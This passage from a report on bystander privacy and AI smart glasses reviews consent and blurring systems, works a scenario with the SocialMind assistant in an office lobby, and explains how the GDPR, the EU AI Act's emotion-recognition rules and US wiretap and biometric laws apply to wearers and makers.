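| Automatic software | Blurring faces, switching off in sensitive places | Protection and agency |
| Sites where people post recordings | Watermark that identifies the device, alerts to people whose faces appear in uploads | Accountability and exposure |

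The first trade-off, which also applies to recording lights, is that a signal strong enough to notice also disturbs people. One experienced user found the idea of a loud voice during photography "so awkward". Another would not buy glasses with an outward-facing display because of how they would look. Of the four signals, the message to nearby phones scored highest for protecting privacy (5.05) and lowest for social acceptability (3.45).

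Consent systems let people on camera refuse, but leave them to do the work of refusing. An experienced user objected that asking them to make a gesture means "transferring the burden to the victim". The problem is clearest with consent requests on the phone. Researchers rated these 5.6 for privacy protection and users rated them 5.8, but users gave them only 2.6 for convenience. One user imagined having to ask 100 people at a tourist site and missing the moment he wanted to film.

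Automatic protections take the decision away from the wearer. Switching off automatically in sensitive places received the highest ratings for protecting privacy, 6.8 from researchers and 6.0 from users, but some participants saw products with compulsory limits as "deliberately crippled". If a clinic switched off every pair of glasses at the door, an autistic patient would lose their assistant just before talking to the doctor. The person on camera may not feel more comfortable either, because she can't see that the software is protecting her.

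The last group of protections helps people trace a recording after somebody has posted it. A watermark can do that only if the maker links each device to a named owner, and one user said he probably wouldn't buy glasses linked to him. An alert system has to store the face of everyone who signs up for it, which a researcher called "an extremely dangerous dataset". Neither system stops anyone from recording, and both would miss an assistant like SocialMind, which posts no pictures.

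Participants' choices depended on the place. For public places, 80% of each group picked the ring of lights, and none of the ten users picked gestures. For places such as offices, the phone-based requests and preferences were more popular, and half the researchers picked sound alerts. For places such as gyms and changing rooms, 60% to 70% wanted the camera to switch off automatically.

These results come from 20 people who rated descriptions, so small differences mean little. Wang and colleagues also compared researchers with users on 48 ratings, and chance alone would make two or three of those differences look significant. A more serious limitation is that every participant was either a researcher or an owner of camera glasses. When they called gestures a burden on the victim, they were speaking for people the study did not include. In the survey, the people on camera wanted prior consent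 more than wearers were willing to ask for it.

The trade-offs also differ between a conversation and a crowd. In a conversation, the wearer has to ask only one person, who is already listening, so a request takes little effort and disturbs nobody. Several participants preferred talking anyway. "Just tell the glasses wearer 'don't record me,' isn't that better?" one user asked. But pressure to say yes, which isn't among the four trade-offs, matters much more between two people who know each other than between a tourist and a passer-by.

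### Signals that a camera can obey

Systems that let people signal a preference all work in roughly the same way. A person sends a signal, the glasses or phone detect it, software links it to that person's face, and the device then blurs the face or leaves it visible.

Cardea, a 2016 system by Jiayu Shu, Rui Zheng and Pan Hui, lets people register their facial features and choose the situations in which they want protection, such as in certain places or with certain companions. When somebody takes a picture with a participating phone, the software looks for registered faces and blurs those of people who want protection in that situation. A person can override their stored preference by making a hand gesture to the camera. The developers reported an overall accuracy of 86%.

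I-Pic, developed the same year by Paarijaat Aditya and colleagues, instead has a person's phone signal by short-range radio that its owner has set a preference, which can differ between work, a night out with friends and the street. A participating camera compares the faces in its picture with those of people nearby and blurs anyone who has refused. The comparison uses a cryptographic method that lets two devices compute a result together without revealing their data to each other, so the facial features and choices of people nearby stay hidden from the photographer's phone. The developers found that the phones of the time could run the system without using too much power.

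People can also signal their choice to a camera without a phone, by wearing clothing printed with a code or a small beacon that emits infrared light or ultrasound. FacePET instead uses infrared lamps to try to dazzle the camera, so it doesn't depend on the camera being designed to detect and respect a signal. But people have to put these things on before they know whether they will meet a camera, and few would do that every morning.

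More recent systems use visible light. Gao and colleagues describe BystandARIA, in which people switch blurring on or off by signaling with an LED. Its developers have only proposed a way to match each signal to a face. Without that step, if two colleagues sit side by side and one signals consent, the software can't identify which face to leave visible.

*BLINDSPOT* (2025) describes a system that lets people signal consent or refusal by hand gesture, light or radio. The software checks that the signal comes from the person whose face it would blur or reveal. This protects against somebody who stands in front of another person and signals in their place, either as a trick or because the place is crowded.

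Most of these systems leave a face visible unless its owner objects. Gao and colleagues also mention SITARA, which blurs faces by default and restores them if the person consents. The default matters because most people will do nothing. With SITARA, a stranger who has never heard of the system stays blurred. A conversation partner who is too polite to object also stays blurred if she says nothing, though the wearer can still ask her to consent.

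All of these signals require software to analyse people, including those who don't want to be analysed. The camera has to capture a gesture before the system can respond to it, and the software has to find a face before it can blur it. Cardea and I-Pic also need a description of the face in advance. People who dislike face recognition therefore have to accept some of it in order to refuse, which isn't necessary when the camera's shutter is closed or the glasses are in a bag.

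Blurring would also be an incomplete refusal for someone talking to a wearer, because it hides her face but leaves the microphones on. SocialMind could still send her words to a language model and write notes about her. To refuse an assistant like that completely, she would need one signal that stops the camera, the microphones and the note-taking.

### Asking through a phone

Augmented-reality glasses can complete an exchange of data in the time it takes to walk past someone, which is not long enough to read a privacy policy. Maximiliane Windl and colleagues (2025) used focus groups and interviews with experts to study consent prompts for such brief encounters, considering both the wearer and the person the glasses are aimed at. They produced a guide for choosing a prompt to suit the situation, but did not measure how often people refuse consent in daily life.

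A phone prompt could have an advantage over a spoken question if it let people refuse privately. For example, a prompt on a conversation partner's phone could request permission for the glasses to analyse her. If she refused, the wearer's display would show only "camera unavailable", the same message that appears when the battery is low or the building forbids cameras. The wearer would not know for certain that she had refused, so refusing would be less awkward. This would work only if the message also appeared often for other reasons. Nobody appears to have tested such a design with friends or colleagues.

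### Why every maker has to take part

A signal protects people only from devices that obey it, and Wang and colleagues point out that makers don't have to support these signals.

Omdia put Meta's share of AI glasses above 80% in the first half of 2026. If only Meta supported a broadcast signal, and 30% of people carried an app that sent it, the signal would take effect in about 24% of encounters (0.8 × 0.3). If every maker supported it, that would rise only to 30%. Getting more people to install the app therefore matters more than adding the last few makers, although anyone who wanted to film secretly could choose a brand that didn't take part.

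Web browsers have tried something similar. From about 2011, they could send websites a "Do Not Track" signal, but most sites ignored it, and the group developing the standard gave up in 2019. A later signal called Global Privacy Control has had more effect because California requires many businesses to honour it. In 2022, the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case that the state's attorney general brought partly because the company ignored the signal. The law would probably also have to require makers of camera glasses to honour such signals, since a camera that strangers can restrict is less attractive to buyers.

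### Limiting when the device captures

Makers could instead build devices that capture less, so that people have less to refuse. Tussa and Heredia's pen-shaped device is one attempt, since the user wears it only during a task.

A conversation partner can see the user put the device on, take it off and perhaps press it, but can't feel it vibrate. Taking it off is therefore the clearest signal for the partner, as it was for the users. A user could ask for permission, put the device on, and take it off when the partner wants to talk privately. Tussa and Heredia did not ask any bystanders how they understood these actions and leave that to future work.

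The paper's illustration shows the user putting the device in a pocket before going back to talking with other people, which is when a social assistant has to stay on. A social assistant would also be much less useful if it waited for the user to press it, because a person who freezes in front of a professor would struggle to reach up and ask a device for help. Even at a desk, some users had to try several times to get a usable picture, and some wanted the device to offer more help without being asked.

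The other approach limits the microphone. Gao and colleagues describe a device called MeMic that powers its microphone only when the wearer speaks. It would leave out nearly everything a conversation partner says, because people seldom talk at the same time. In a large set of American phone calls that Stephen Levinson and Francisco Torreira analysed in 2015, speakers overlapped less than 5% of the time.

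*SocialMind* needs the partner's words to suggest a reply, but an assistant that only looks up facts related to what the wearer is saying, as *ChatAR* does, could work without them. Although its help would be less tailored, the partner would have much less to consent to. The wearer's own words can still reveal what the partner said, because people often repeat what they have just heard.

### Ten minutes with a colleague

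Suppose an engineer wears SocialMind while talking to a colleague for ten minutes at a table in the office lobby. After four minutes, two strangers walk past, and each is in view for five seconds.

The engineer should ask his colleague before switching the assistant on. If it were already running, at three images a second, it would capture 36 images of her during his twelve-second question, before she could answer. In this case he asks first and she says yes.

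The strangers haven't heard the question. Each appears in up to 15 images, and if they are chatting, the microphones may pick up a dozen words. To refuse by gesture, they would have to notice the glasses, know the gesture and make it within five seconds. A broadcast preference would work even if they noticed nothing, provided they had installed the app and the glasses supported it. A filter like BystandAR, which sorts people by whether the wearer is interacting with them, would require no action from either stranger and would probably protect both in the images, but it would not remove their words from the audio.

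After seven minutes, the colleague mentions that she has applied for another job. She regrets saying so and asks him to turn the glasses off, which he does. This prevents the assistant from analysing up to 540 images from the last three minutes, but it has already analysed up to 1,260. It also sends speech to the language model every two seconds, even in mid-sentence, so her remark about the job has almost certainly reached the model.

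SocialMind is also designed to keep facts like a job application in its notes. Turning off the glasses stops further capture but doesn't delete the remark. For her refusal to have full effect, the engineer would need a command to delete the notes and the stored transcript, and the company running the language model would have to delete its copy. Yang and colleagues don't describe such a command.

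A device like the Pen would have shown her that the session was over. A speech-triggered microphone would probably have missed her remark, but if the engineer had replied "You're leaving us?", the software would have picked it up from his reply.

### Who has to tell people, under European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, assigns duties to the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, applied this idea to smart glasses on 13 October 2026. Rijo (2026) explains in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers to meet GDPR* that the board's position is preliminary and does not bind any company.

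According to the EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), wearers have no duties under the GDPR if they use the glasses for a purely personal or household activity. This household exemption covers someone who shares a photo with a friend or uses the glasses to translate a private conversation. The EDPB wants regulators to interpret the exemption narrowly. A wearer who posts a video on a public account, or who uses the glasses for work or politics, becomes a data controller and has to inform the people recorded. An exempt wearer may still break other laws, such as criminal law.

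The exemption does not cover companies. If a company's software analyses a picture from the glasses to answer the wearer's question, the company is processing the data of anyone else in the picture for purposes it helped to set. It may then be a controller with its own duty to inform those people, and the EDPB concludes that it should not rely on wearers to inform them. Google's terms, for example, forbid wearers from recording people without permission, but on this reasoning this clause can't replace any duty Google itself has.

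A wearer who is exempt from the GDPR has no duty under it to tell anyone about the camera, so if companies could leave that job to wearers, a conversation partner might have no right to be told by anybody. The EDPB's chair, Anu Talus, wants warnings that are hard to ignore, such as bright lights, sounds, phone notifications or distinctive designs. Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, considers in *Smart glasses* that an indicator light alone does not meet the duty to inform.

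The GDPR may leave a gap if everything runs on the device. A company that never receives or uses the data might not be a controller. If a friend then wore such an assistant at a private dinner, the GDPR might not require anyone to give the other guests an explanation. On-device processing would protect the guests from the company but weaken their right to know about the camera.

Regulators differ mainly in whom they would hold responsible when wearers don't tell people about their smart glasses. Norwegian and French authorities largely asked wearers to inform people nearby and asked the public to stay alert, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Hamburg's regulator examined Meta's glasses and concluded that both Meta and wearers are responsible for getting permission, PPC Land reported. These positions are compatible with the EDPB's, which also wants wearers to tell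 people about the glasses.

The EDPB considers valid consent from non-users difficult to obtain, and Rijo reports that it also thinks companies would struggle to justify training AI on non-users' images without consent. Soares (2026), in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage to Train*, quotes Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, who points out that people can't opt out unless they know about the recording and then walk up to the wearer to ask for its deletion. A conversation partner is already close enough to ask, so the main obstacle is knowing about the recording. In a survey by the German group HateAid, 61% of adults did not correctly recognise the light on the glasses as a recording signal.

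A company would usually need explicit consent to use SocialMind's face matching, because the GDPR gives special protection to biometric data that identifies a person. A conversation partner who says "sure, no problem" to a vague question about glasses has probably not given explicit consent.

Courts may soon clarify some of this. Dutch groups asked an Amsterdam court on 26 November to halt sales of Meta's AI glasses, and Soares expects a ruling by 24 December. Two days before the Dutch request, German consumer organisations sued Ray-Ban, arguing that it didn't tell buyers that using the glasses in public can breach privacy law. EU governments support a change that could, in some circumstances, let companies keep using people's data for AI training after they object. A person who found out about a recording too late would then have less chance of keeping it out of a model.

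### The duty to tell people about emotion recognition

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act contains a separate rule for software that infers emotions. The European Commission says the article has applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm Reed Smith confirms that this includes the rule on emotion recognition, although amendments in July postponed other parts of the act.

The rule applies to deployers, the people or organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. They must tell everyone exposed to emotion recognition that it is operating, no later than when the exposure begins. Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) allow them to do this orally, so a wearer could meet the legal duty as well as the social one by asking before the conversation. The notice need not explain why the system is in use, though privacy law may require that. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, a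 law firm's summary, gives a wearable that infers mood as an example of a system under this rule. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

SocialMind would fall partly within the definition. The act covers software that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as the shape and movement of a face. Its introductory text excludes software that only detects an obvious expression, such as a frown, unless it uses the expression to infer an emotion. A "frowning" label might therefore fall outside the rule if the software inferred nothing more from it, but the labels "confusion", "sadness" and "anger" are much harder to exclude.

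Only deployers have to give this notice, and people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes are exempt. The maker does not have to give the notice in their place, though it still has other duties under the act and the GDPR. Neither law requires a friend who reads your mood through glasses at dinner to tell you.

The act prohibits inferring emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Telling people about a prohibited use does not make it lawful. The table shows how the two laws would probably treat a wearer whose assistant infers emotions.

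| Situation | Wearer's duties under the GDPR | Wearer's duties on emotion recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Dinner with a friend, nothing posted | None | None |
| Same dinner, video posted on a public account | Must inform the people in the video | Probably none, if the wearer has no professional purpose |
| Sales meeting with a customer | Wearer or employer must inform the customer | Wearer or employer must tell the customer |
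| Talk with a colleague at work | Wearer or employer must inform the colleague | Prohibited, with exceptions for medical or safety reasons |

The engineer in the lobby falls under the last row, so on a plain reading his colleague's "yes" would not make it lawful for his glasses to label her as confused. The drafters were mainly concerned with employers who monitor staff, and courts have not yet decided whether the ban covers an employee who uses such software on a colleague. The student who talks to a professor at a conference is harder to classify. The Commission treats students who use AI for homework as private users, but networking for an academic career seems more professional.

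### Recording speech in the United States

American rules on recording speech focus on whether the people talking agreed to it. Federal wiretap law lets someone record a conversation they are taking part in without telling the others, unless they do it to commit a crime or another wrong. About a dozen states, including California, require everyone's consent, at least for private conversations. Oregon requires anyone who records a face-to-face conversation to make sure that everyone taking part knows, and a federal appeals court upheld that law in January 2025.

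Asking permission to record can therefore be a courtesy in one state and a legal requirement in another. In New York, the engineer could legally record his colleague's voice without asking her. In California, doing so could be a crime if she reasonably believed that nobody was recording. Federal law also covers using a device to acquire the contents of speech, so these rules may still apply to an assistant that transcribes a conversation without saving the audio.

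The engineer isn't part of the conversation between the strangers in the lobby, so can't consent for them. But federal law protects spoken words only when the speaker can reasonably expect privacy, and two people chatting as they walk past an occupied table probably can't expect that.

Wiretap laws also leave out most of what the camera does, because neither a silent video of the colleague nor the label "confused" contains speech. Illinois requires written consent before a private party collects a scan of someone's facial geometry, and SocialMind's face matching might well need that consent. Elsewhere in the country, a wearer who asks permission to record a colleague's voice may have no legal duty to mention that the glasses are also analyzing her face.
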